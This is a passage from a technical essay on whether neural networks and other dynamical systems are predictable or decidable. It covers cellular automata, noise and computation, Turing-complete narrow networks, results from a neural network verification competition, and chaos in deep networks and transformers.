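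Rule 146, for example, produces rows that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided them into blocks of three, and replaced a block with 1 if all three cells were 1 and with 0 otherwise. The coarse row then follows rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. This works because, under rule 146, three consecutive 1s can arise only from five consecutive 1s. A 300-cell run of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end with every step and is gone after 150 steps, whatever happens in the rest of the row. The forecast does not cover the smaller patterns, which may go on changing unpredictably.

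They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16, which include rule 30, have no coarse version or whether the computers they used were too slow to find one.

Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible, yet one thing about it can be predicted. It never produces the pattern 01010, although the pattern can be present at the start. Trying all 128 rows of seven cells confirms this, since seven cells determine the next values of the middle five. If 01010 counts as 1 and every other block of five as 0, the coarse row consists entirely of 0s from the first coarse step on. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this prediction trivial, but rule 110 can run any program, and the prediction holds for all of them.

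The predictable features of a system may not be the ones people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which every cell contains a letter and a digit, with the letters following rule 110 and the digits following rule 128. The digits are easy to predict, but predicting them doesn't help someone who is interested in the letters.

### What a little noise does

Suppose every bounce in the decimal version of Moore's encoding also shifts the particle by a random distance of up to a millionth. These shifts scramble the digits from about the seventh onwards, which hold the symbols more than six squares from the head. If the head later moves towards those squares, each step stretches the number and brings the scrambled digits forward, until the machine reads random symbols.

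A better code only partly solves the problem. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes the standard trick of writing the numbers in base 4 using only the digits 0 and 2. The number is then at most 1/6 if the symbol under the head is 0, and at least 1/2 if it is 1, so a small error can't make the machine misread that symbol. But a tape of n squares still needs about n accurate digits, and with noise of a fixed size only a fixed number are accurate.

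Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, prove a general theorem about such systems. They assume that:

- the states lie in a bounded region with a fixed number of coordinates;
- a computer can calculate the rule to any desired accuracy;
- after every step, chance moves the state to a random point within a distance ε of where the rule put it.

For almost every ε greater than zero, an algorithm can then calculate all the system's long-run statistical behaviour to any desired accuracy. This also holds for non-uniform noise, as long as the noise spreads the state over a range of values with a density that a computer can calculate.

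The proof works because noise sets a smallest scale. Every kind of long-run behaviour covers at least a ball of radius ε, and only finitely many separate balls of that size fit into a bounded region. A program can divide the region into small cells, work out which cells can lead to which, and look for groups of cells that the system never leaves. If the groups overlap, the program tries smaller cells. Once they are separate, it can calculate how often the system visits each part of a group. Without noise, different kinds of behaviour can be interwoven at every scale, in which case no cells are small enough to separate them.

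Noise can make the logistic map's long-run statistics computable when they otherwise would not be. Without noise and at r = 4, a simple formula gives how often a typical population is near each value. *How to Lose at Monte Carlo* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2019) proves that at some other values of r, almost every starting population has the same long-run frequencies, but no algorithm can compute them, even with access to as many digits of r as it needs. Rojas and Yampolsky adjust r ever more finely to make the population spend almost all its time near certain unstable cycles, in proportions they can choose almost freely. Such values of r are rare. If a small random shift follows every step, the theorem of Braverman, Grigo and Rojas applies, and the frequencies become computable for almost every size of shift.

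Noise makes single steps harder to predict. Someone who knows the exact starting point of a noiseless particle can calculate its millionth bounce, but with noise they can't calculate even the next one exactly. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve, so it occasionally moves the particle's state a long way. In a bounded region, the particle therefore eventually reaches every block with probability 1. That leaves the question of how often it reaches each block, which is computable.

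The assumption of a bounded region is essential. On an endless line, a system could store its tape as a whole number. A large enough whole number can encode a tape of any length, and noise of up to 0.1 never turns a 7 into an 8. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas conjecture that noise always removes this kind of uncomputability in systems with a fixed number of coordinates. They mention that an ordinary computer with unlimited storage resists noise and could still run any program. But each added storage cell adds a coordinate, so the number of coordinates would have no limit.

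### Computing power and memory

A noisy system can still compute, but noise limits its memory. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2015) defines a system's memory as the most information it can carry from one step to the next. A single coordinate between 0 and 1 with noise of size ε carries about log₂(1/ε) bits, so halving the noise adds one bit. If ε is one millionth, the coordinate carries about 20 bits, enough to distinguish roughly a million positions.

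They propose that memory limits what any physical system can compute, even in unlimited time. A system with s bits of memory could solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as some fixed power of s. This is a postulate about physics, but they prove a version of it for systems with Gaussian noise and sufficiently smooth rules. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2015) gives the details and shows that the limit is close to the best possible, so a system with 20 usable bits can carry out computations that need about 20 bits.

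A calculation that needs little memory can still take a very long time. A system with one coordinate and noise of a millionth has about a million distinguishable states, which a laptop can list. A system with 1,000 such coordinates has about 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ states. The theorem guarantees that an algorithm exists for the larger system too, but nobody could finish a calculation that had to go through all its states.

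Maass and Orponen had already applied similar reasoning to neural networks in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and feed their own state back in at each step. Without noise, some of these networks can simulate any Turing machine. Maass and Orponen proved that with almost any realistic noise in the units, however weak, such a network can recognise only regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. For example, a machine needs only two states to check whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s, but no fixed number of states is enough to check whether it contains as many 1s as 0s. The limit holds even if the network has extra time or weights with infinitely many digits.

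They also proved that for every regular language of sequences built from two symbols, some network recognises it without mistakes, provided that the noise never shifts a unit by more than a certain amount. Gaussian noise has no maximum, and Bournez and Pouly report that networks with such noise cannot even recognise all regular languages. Suppose a network has to remember whether a sequence began with a 1, and noise flips this memory with probability 0.001 at each step. After 5,000 steps, its answer is hardly better than a coin toss. If the probability were 10⁻²⁰, the network would be reliable for any sequence people are likely to give it. The impossibility result is about sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't show that a noisy network is useless for ordinary ones.

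### Error correction and random sampling

Most neural networks today run on digital chips, which remove small disturbances before they can add up. A chip represents each bit as a high or a low voltage, and each stage of the circuit pushes the voltage back towards one of these two levels. Designers can reduce the remaining errors by running several copies of a unit and taking a majority vote. If each of three copies independently fails once in 1,000 operations, the vote is wrong only about three times in a million. Maass and Orponen point out that such methods never reduce the error to zero, and that the result can't be more reliable than the unit that produces the final output.

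Digital machines can therefore get more memory by adding cells, without storing information in ever finer digits. A computer with a gigabyte of memory has 8 billion usable bits. Because such a computer is finite, no question about it is strictly undecidable, but it has far too many states for anyone to list. The theorems about noise are a strong objection to the claim that a neural network is undecidable because its numbers have infinitely many digits, but they don't show that a network on a digital chip is easy to predict.

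Rounding on such chips always gives the same result for the same calculation, so it is not noise in the theorem's sense. But like noise, it removes distant digits. A number stored in 16 bits can encode at most 16 squares of a two-symbol tape, whatever the network's weights.

The random choice of tokens in a language model looks more like the theorem's noise. At temperatures above zero, nobody can be sure of the next token, but someone with the weights and the prompt can run the model many times and measure how often it gives each answer. If the software passes only the last 1,000 tokens to the model, the process is a Markov chain, which means that it has a finite number of possible contexts and fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. An algorithm can in principle calculate the chain's long-run frequencies. This follows from the limit on the context, so it would also be true at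 a temperature of zero. In practice the calculation is impossible, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full contexts.

Unlike the theorem's noise, sampling does not damage what the system has already stored. In Moore's particle, every random shift disturbs the whole position, including the digits that hold distant parts of the tape. In a language model, chance affects only the choice of the new token. The software records that token exactly, and earlier text stays unchanged while it remains in the context.

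Sampling can still spoil a computation by choosing a wrong token, but how often this happens depends on the model's probabilities. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99999 at every step, about 99 percent of 1,000-token runs contain no errors. Some software excludes unlikely tokens, and if only the correct one remains, sampling introduces no error. An agent that can save text to files and read it back is no longer limited to its context window, and sampling does not alter the saved files unless the agent overwrites them.

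## A small neural network that can run any program

A neural network's state is a list of numbers, so it can hold a Turing machine's tape much as the position of Moore's particle does. In 1991, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a suitable network that feeds its state back into itself can simulate any Turing machine. Arguments that neural networks are undecidable usually rest on results like this.

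### A tape written in 1s and 3s

The units in such a network can only multiply, add and apply a simple continuous function, which makes it hard to read a digit. Suppose a tape of 0s and 1s is written as a binary fraction. The tape 0111…, with 1s continuing forever, gives the same number as the tape 1000…, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimals. A continuous function also can't reproduce the first digit's jump from 0 to 1 when the number reaches one half.

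Siegelmann and Sontag avoided both problems by writing the tape in base 4 and using only the digits 1 and 3. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1, and a 1 becomes the digit 3. The tape 101 therefore has the digits 3, 1, 3, and its number is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375

Multiplying the code by 4 gives 3.4375. The whole part is 3, so the first symbol is 1. Subtracting 3 leaves 0.4375, the code for the rest of the tape, 01. Multiplying by 4 again gives 1.75. The whole part is now 1, so the next symbol is 0, and the remaining 0.75 is the code for the final 1.

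Every tape that starts with 0 has a number between 1/4 and 1/2, and every tape that starts with 1 has a number between 3/4 and 1. No tape has a number in the gap between these ranges, so a continuous function can equal 1 on the lower range and 3 on the upper one, and climb from 1 to 3 in the gap. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, build such a function from ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

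first digit of x = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾)

For x = 0.859375, this gives 1 + 2.875 − 0.875 = 3. The network can then calculate 4x − 3 to remove the digit. To put a new symbol at the front of a tape, it adds the symbol's digit to x and divides the sum by 4.

A single number can therefore serve as a stack, a pile of symbols with only the top one accessible. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains that two stacks are enough to imitate a Turing machine. Each stack holds half of the tape, as each coordinate of Moore's particle does, and when the head moves, the network moves a symbol from one stack to the other.

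### Four neurons wide

Siegelmann and Sontag did not try to make their network narrow, but Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that layers of four neurons are enough to simulate any Turing machine exactly. For each machine, they construct a ReLU network N that takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. The network is therefore an iterated map, x(t+1) = N(x(t)), and the number of iterations is proportional to the number of steps the machine takes.

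The first number holds the tape to the left of the head. The second starts with a few digits for the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. The third is scratch space, and the fourth is an alarm. The network is narrow but may have many layers, because the number of layers grows with the size of the machine's rule table. If the machine is universal, meaning that it reads a description of another machine from its tape, then one fixed network can run every program, and only the starting numbers have to change.

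The alarm is the new part of the proof. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not codes for any tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and the code never uses the digits 0 and 2. If the network started from such a number, it might reach the region that means "the machine has stopped" even if the machine never stops. This matters because safety checks cover whole ranges of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph.

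The network checks each digit when it comes to the front. It can't convert every input into a valid code first, because gaps separate the valid codes, and a continuous function that produced only valid codes would have to send the whole range of inputs to a single code. When the network starts from 1/8, the alarm rises from 0 to 1/2 at the first step and can never fall after that. The region that means "stopped" contains only states in which the alarm is 0, so this starting point can't produce a false result.

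### Three levels of difficulty

Bournez and colleagues use this network to measure how hard it is to answer a certain type of question. Given a network four neurons wide, a starting region and a target region, is there a starting point from which the network reaches the target within T steps? The difficulty depends on how one writes the limit T:

| Limit on steps | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
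| T in unary (T strokes) | NP-complete | A computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" quickly, and a fast way to answer these questions would give one for all questions with such proofs. |
| T in binary | NEXP-complete | The same, except that the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. |
| No limit | Undecidable | No single algorithm answers every question of this type correctly. |

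The notation matters because computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time against the length of the question. In unary, a limit of one million steps takes a million strokes to write, so simulating that many steps is modest work for a question that long. In binary, the same limit takes only 20 digits, and each extra digit doubles the number of steps.

In the unary case, a starting point from which the network reaches the target proves that the answer is "yes." Anyone can check such a point by running the network, but finding one may be hard. No known method is fast for every NP-complete question, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists for NEXP-complete questions.

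With no limit on the number of steps, the network reaches the target if and only if the machine it simulates stops, so the halting theorem applies. Whether the network reaches the target is therefore undecidable even if the tester knows the exact starting point, as with Moore's particle.

Making a network narrow therefore does not make it easy to analyse. Even a single pass through a network four neurons wide leads to an NP-complete question, although networks one neuron wide are easy. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help either, because estimating an output's lowest value with an error of less than 1/4 is just as hard at all three levels.

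All of this assumes that the network calculates exactly. Bournez and colleagues also study networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLU, which can only approximate the original construction. They prove that deciding whether such a network can come within a small distance of the target is NP-complete for networks six neurons wide when T is written in unary. They leave the binary case open because the approximation would need far more precision than the proof can provide.

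### Exact numbers and finite memory

Each time the head moves to another square, the network multiplies one of its numbers, including any error in it, by 4. After k moves in the same direction, an error ε has grown to about 4ᵏ·ε. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, and each base-4 digit takes two of them, so the number holds about 26 symbols of tape. Two tapes that differ only in their thirtieth symbol are stored as the same number, so the network cannot treat them differently. Many large networks use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has 8 significant bits, enough for about four symbols.

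A programmer could instead run the network with exact fractions. The fractions would grow longer as the tape filled up, so the computer's memory would serve as the tape.

With numbers of a fixed size, the network has finite memory, so it must eventually repeat a state. Four 64-bit numbers allow at most 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷, so this happens within that many steps. A tester can detect the repetition without storing all the states by running two copies from the same starting point, one twice as fast as the other, until both are in the same state again. By then the faster copy has passed through every state the network will ever reach, so if it hasn't entered the target region, it never will.

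The question is therefore decidable. But in the worst case, the test would take more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion steps per second, and it would cover only one starting point.

Finite precision restricts recurrent networks in the same way as the noise Maass and Orponen studied. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks of on-off units can recognise only regular languages if they have finite precision and perform a fixed number of operations per symbol. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof by Korsky and a co-author that finite-precision recurrent ReLU networks have the same limit.

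Bournez and colleagues choose every weight so that the network imitates a Turing machine. They show that there are networks of this size that no algorithm can fully analyse, but leave open whether training ever produces one. According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), training by small adjustments is unlikely to easily find a construction that relies on unlimited precision.

Bournez and colleagues list trained networks among their open problems. They also believe the two highest levels of difficulty would disappear for networks that never move two states further apart. Such a network could not magnify distant digits until they were large enough to read.

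### A tape made of text

A language model can write its tape out as text instead of encoding it in the digits of its numbers. Current language models are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each token can use all the earlier tokens in the context. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved that transformers are Turing-complete, but it assumed numbers of unlimited precision, as Siegelmann and Sontag had.

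Later proofs use chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A longer chain means more passes through the network, and so more computation, and the text stores the intermediate results. As Bournez and colleagues report, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers can solve more kinds of problems when they take more of these steps. With enough steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. The numbers inside it need enough precision to tell positions in the text apart, which takes only a few more bits for a text ten times as long.

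This avoids the worst problem with the base-4 code, which is that it needs two more bits for every symbol. But it is still only a proof that suitable weights exist, and it assumes that the text can grow without limit, whereas real models have a limited context.

In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans used a simple program to connect a trained language model to an external memory. The model was Google's Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training). The program looked up text in the memory, gave it to the model as a prompt and stored the response. Schuurmans wrote prompts that made the model carry out the rules of a universal Turing machine with 15 internal states and two symbols. The machine has at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so he could check that the model responded correctly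 to each one. With the temperature set to zero and unlimited memory, the combined system can run any program without changes to the model's weights.

Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro move along a text of unlimited length, reading near the front and adding its output to the end. With a single prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a system that can run any program.

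A network trained for other purposes can therefore be part of a universal computer. But the network's task is so simple that a printed table with 30 rows could replace Flan-U-PaLM, and the system would still be universal as long as it had the same unlimited memory. That unlimited memory makes it undecidable whether the whole system ever stops. The table itself is predictable, and a tester can check everything the model contributes by going through 30 cases.

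The experiments are also weak evidence about how the same models behave in ordinary use. Schuurmans's prompts make the model follow a fixed set of rules. Whether it would give dangerous advice in a conversation of at most 1,000 tokens is a separate question, which is decidable if someone can define "dangerous" precisely.

AI agents that save and read files come closer to these systems. Their memory is finite, but it has too many possible states to list. A limit on the number of steps, like the counter Melo and colleagues suggest, is more useful than finite memory, because a tester who knows everything the agent will read can then run a copy of the agent to the end.

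### What verification tools can prove

Engineers have made the most progress on questions about a single pass through a network. A verification tool takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a required property of the output. It searches for a proof that the property holds for every input in the region, or for an input that violates it. A typical property is that an image classifier gives the same answer if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker.

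Most tools calculate a range that must contain each output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of why the method matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. One layer calculates y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds y₁ and y₂. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that stores only a range for each number calculates that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so it gives their sum a range of −4 to 4. More precise tools track how each number depends on the inputs.

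If the range is still too wide to prove the property, the tool can pick a ReLU whose input might be positive or negative and examine the two cases separately. Repeating this eventually settles the question, but n such units can lead to 2ⁿ cases.

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks seven tools on 25 sets of problems, with networks that range from 275 parameters to 138 million. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had won every year since 2021, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues.

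It won again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The second-placed tool, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple tool, entered for comparison, settled 1,551.

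These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

| What the network does | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | 80 |
| Classifies sentences from numerical summaries | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
| Classifies small images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 |
| Classifies small images into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 |
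| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 |

The tools have improved a lot since researchers first verified the aircraft networks. Some of the problems took days then, and others never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

The 94 percent figure applies to the chosen problems, not to everything people would like to know about neural networks. Participants propose the problems and vote on which to include in the main part, and they have reason to favour problems their tools can handle. Some of the problems for VGG-16, the largest network, allow only one pixel to change. The α,β-CROWN team made the two image-classifying transformers small because transformers are hard to verify. The two networks have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of images correctly.

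The sentence classifier is the closest of these to a language model. One version has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate, larger language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. The tools check that the classifier gives the right answer at every point in a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. The proof does not cover the larger model, which might turn some other paraphrase into numbers outside the box.

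The best tool, α,β-CROWN, still fails to settle a noticeable share of harder problems. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs easier, then ran the tool on 10,000 images for each. After 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems remained unsettled. For one network, 14 percent were unsettled. Another network classified 84 percent of its images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66 percent that the answer would stay correct under small changes to the image.

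Computer memory is another limit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the standard methods must fit all of a network's weights and large tables of intermediate results on one graphics processor. They divided the weights between two processors and completed a proof for one of the networks that sort images into 100 types. In proofs that split into many cases, they found that data about individual neurons took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights solves only part of the problem. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than 700 times as large as VGG-16, and it runs again for every token.

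The tools can also be wrong. In 2026, the organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the tool in fourth place. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a further difficulty because many tools analyze a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the network people use rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts can depend on how the software does the calculation. A proof about the exact network may therefore fail in a few borderline cases on a real computer, unless the tool accounts for rounding.

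Some of the competition's problems concern systems that run in a loop with no limit on the number of steps. Engineers can sometimes prove such a system safe by finding a region of safe states in which every state leads to another state in the region. A system that starts there stays safe forever, and the proof only has to check one step from every state in the region. One set of problems requires proofs of this kind for simulated control tasks with two to six variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

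The undecidability theorem means no algorithm can find such a region for every safe system. Engineers can train a second network to describe the region, adjust that network whenever the verification tool finds a counterexample, and stop when the proof succeeds. For a language model, the region would be a set of acceptable texts that the model could only extend into other texts in the set, so someone would again have to define "acceptable".

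## How small differences grow or shrink across a network's layers

A small difference between two inputs can grow or shrink as it passes through a network's layers. If each of 50 layers makes the difference 1.1 times as large, it ends up about 117 times its original size. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9 instead, only about half a percent of it remains. Sound can grow or fade in a similar way between a microphone and its loudspeaker, except that it goes around the same loop many times, while a network's signal passes through many different layers once.

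### Chaos in random networks

Researchers first worked out when such growth produces chaos in networks that do have a loop. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, studied a large recurrent network with random connections. It receives no input from outside, and nobody trains it. Their model runs in continuous time, but Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, also gives a version in steps, which in its simplest form is

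xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · tanh(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ is the state of unit i, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. The connection strengths are random numbers with mean 0 and variance g²/N, where N is the number of units, so g measures their overall strength.

When the units' activity is close to zero, each step multiplies it by about g. If g is below 1, the activity dies out, and so does any difference between two starting states. If g is above 1, weak activity grows until tanh limits it. Sompolinsky and colleagues calculated that very large networks become chaotic as soon as g passes 1. The strong connections stretch small differences, and tanh keeps the state within bounds, much as folding does in the logistic map.

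A network of N units has N Lyapunov exponents, because differences in different directions can grow or shrink at different rates. The 1988 paper calculated the largest one and left the others as an open problem. Clark solved it for very large networks, starting from a derivation by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The number of positive exponents is proportional to N, so doubling the network's size doubles the number of directions in which small differences grow. But in earlier simulations of the continuous-time model, the attractor had fewer than about N/10 dimensions, however strong the connections were, which means fewer than about 100 for a chaotic network of 1,000 units.

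These results show that neural networks with feedback can be chaotic, and that weakening their connections enough removes the chaos. We can't infer from them how a trained recurrent network behaves, because training replaces the random weights. For example, a network that has learned to remember one bit needs two states that persist despite small disturbances.

### From order to chaos with depth

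Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, applied this theory to deep networks without a loop. They gave every layer its own random weights, with variance σ²/N, and its own random biases, which are constants added to the units' inputs. Whether small differences grow or shrink depends on

χ₁ = σ² · average of φ′(h)²

where φ is the function each unit applies, φ′ is its slope, and h stands for the inputs that reach the units. Larger weights make differences grow. Units with very large inputs hardly pass differences on, because tanh is almost flat there.

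χ₁ is the average factor by which a layer multiplies the square of a small random difference. If each layer multiplies the difference itself by 1.1, χ₁ is 1.21, and if each layer multiplies it by 0.9, χ₁ is 0.81. A network with χ₁ below 1 is in the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even nearly identical inputs become less alike until their similarity settles at a lower level, typically after about 20 layers.

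Some growth in differences is useful because a network cannot distinguish inputs once its layers have made them alike. Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through simulated networks. In the chaotic phase, the circle became a tangled curve whose curvature grew exponentially with depth. They proved that shallow networks cannot efficiently compute such complicated functions.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed why this matters for training. The training algorithm adjusts each weight in an early layer according to how a small change there would affect the final error. It calculates this effect backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the squared size of the result by χ₁. With 50 layers and χ₁ = 0.81, the result at the first layer is about half a percent of its original size, so the early weights barely change. With χ₁ = 1.21,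 it is about 117 times its original size, so the changes to the early weights are too large.

In the ordered phase, the distance over which a network can carry information about its input is

ξ = −1 / ln χ₁

layers. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on small images and found that training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ. That is about 28 layers for χ₁ = 0.81 and about 600 for χ₁ = 0.99. At χ₁ = 1 the limit disappears, so very deep networks of this kind can only be trained if they start close to the boundary.

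Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units, removes this sharp boundary. When the same image goes through the network twice, dropout switches off different units each time, so the two copies differ. Switching off just 1 percent of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

Researchers call the boundary between the two phases the edge of chaos. At this boundary, a small random difference comes out of each layer about as large as it went in, so the name can wrongly suggest that the best networks are barely under control. The theory describes a network before training, and training can move it away from the boundary. The theory covers only networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and it excludes activation functions without an upper limit, such as ReLU.

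### Why layers have only finite-time exponents

The Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate over an unlimited number of steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers. Poole and colleagues therefore call the growth "transient chaos". One can still calculate an average over the layers that exist, using the Jacobian of each layer, which is the matrix of derivatives that says how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. Multiplying the Jacobians of all L layers gives the effect of the whole network, and the finite-time exponent is

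Λ = (1/L) · ln(largest stretch of J_L ⋯ J₂J₁)

where the largest stretch is the factor for the direction in which a small difference grows most.

A finite-time exponent depends on the units of measurement. Expressing a 12-layer network's output as a percentage instead of a fraction makes every difference in the output 100 times as large and raises Λ by ln(100)/12, or about 0.38. That could turn a negative exponent into a positive one, even though the network is no harder to predict. Over an unlimited number of steps, a single change of scale would have no effect on the average.

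The fixed depth also limits how much precision a forecaster can lose. With the logistic map at r = 4, a forecaster eventually loses every correct digit, however many they started with. With a network that enlarges differences 117 times, they lose about two, so someone who knows the input to 16 digits still knows the output to about 14. A positive finite-time exponent means that a network is sensitive to small differences in its input, but this sensitivity sets no prediction horizon unless the output returns as input.

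### Which parts of a transformer stretch differences?

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, which the layers update. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Normalization rescales the list to a standard size before it enters either block. A residual connection then adds the block's output to the list as it was before rescaling.

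Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how much the attention and feed-forward blocks stretch small differences in a trained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and found similar results in one with 3.8 billion. The largest stretch was above 1 for both blocks in every layer, so each could enlarge some small differences. Attention can do this because changing one token also changes the weights it uses to average the tokens. Averaging with fixed weights cannot enlarge a difference. The largest stretch of attention grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so it roughly doubles when the text is four times as long.

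Normalization counteracts this growth. If an earlier block has made a list three times the standard size, normalization divides the list by three, along with any difference between two versions of it. It also removes the part of a difference that only scales the list up or down. But if a list is below the standard size, normalization enlarges it and any remaining difference.

The role of residual connections is less clear. The abstract of *Chaos in reason* lists both them and normalization as stabilising influences, but its analysis shows that residual connections carry differences forward, including the part that normalization removes from the block's input. When the block's output is added to the original list, the difference in the output can enlarge the existing difference or partly cancel it, depending on the directions of the two. Jaca and colleagues also cite a 2017 result by Yang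 and Schoenholz that in random networks, residual connections make growth or decay across layers slower than exponential.

Measuring each part separately does not show what the whole network does, so Jaca and colleagues also followed small random differences through all the layers. The differences grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial difference, except when they were so small that 16-bit rounding hid them. The network was therefore sensitive to small differences, but they did not grow exponentially at a steady rate from layer to layer. The paper's broader argument that language models are chaotic relies mainly on the text the models generate.

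*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tests larger disturbances by moving a model's internal state to a different point at one layer and letting the remaining layers run. The state returned towards its usual path more reliably after disturbances in the middle layers than after disturbances at the beginning or near the end. The weaker recovery near the end is not surprising, because few layers remain in which the state can recover.

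### Stretching in different directions

A layer can have a large maximum stretch and still shrink most differences. The 1.5-billion-parameter model uses 1,536 numbers per token. If a layer made differences in one direction ten times as large and halved those in the other 1,535, a random difference would shrink to about 56 percent of its size, because hardly any of it would lie in the stretched direction.

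How much a difference grows across several layers also depends on whether those layers stretch the same directions. If two layers each triple horizontal differences and shrink vertical ones to a third, together they make a horizontal difference nine times larger. If the second layer instead triples vertical differences and shrinks horizontal ones to a third, differences in both directions return to their original size.

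Farid found that training pushes language models towards the second case. He measured two small models from the Pythia series, whose developers published copies saved at different points in training:

| | 6-layer model, before training | 6-layer model, after training | 12-layer model, before training | 12-layer model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical largest stretch of one layer | 2.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 9 |
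| Stretch of the whole network, averaged per layer | 2.4 | about 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Alignment between layers (1 = perfect) | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The single-layer figures exclude growth that only reflects larger numbers in the token lists, but the whole-network figures include it. Across all its layers, each trained model can enlarge a difference about a thousandfold in the worst direction. If every layer had stretched the difference as much as it could, the factor would have been around 10⁸ in the smaller model and more than 10¹³ in the larger one.

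Multiplying together each layer's largest stretch can therefore greatly exaggerate how sensitive a network is. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and the models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones may behave differently. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated the Jacobians of every layer in three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. According to Jaca and colleagues, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the layers concentrate differences in fewer and fewer directions with depth.

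### Does normalization hold networks near the boundary?

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that after normalization, a token's list of numbers lies on a fixed ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), however large the numbers were before. This keeps the state bounded, but that alone does not show whether small differences grow, because chaotic systems are bounded too.

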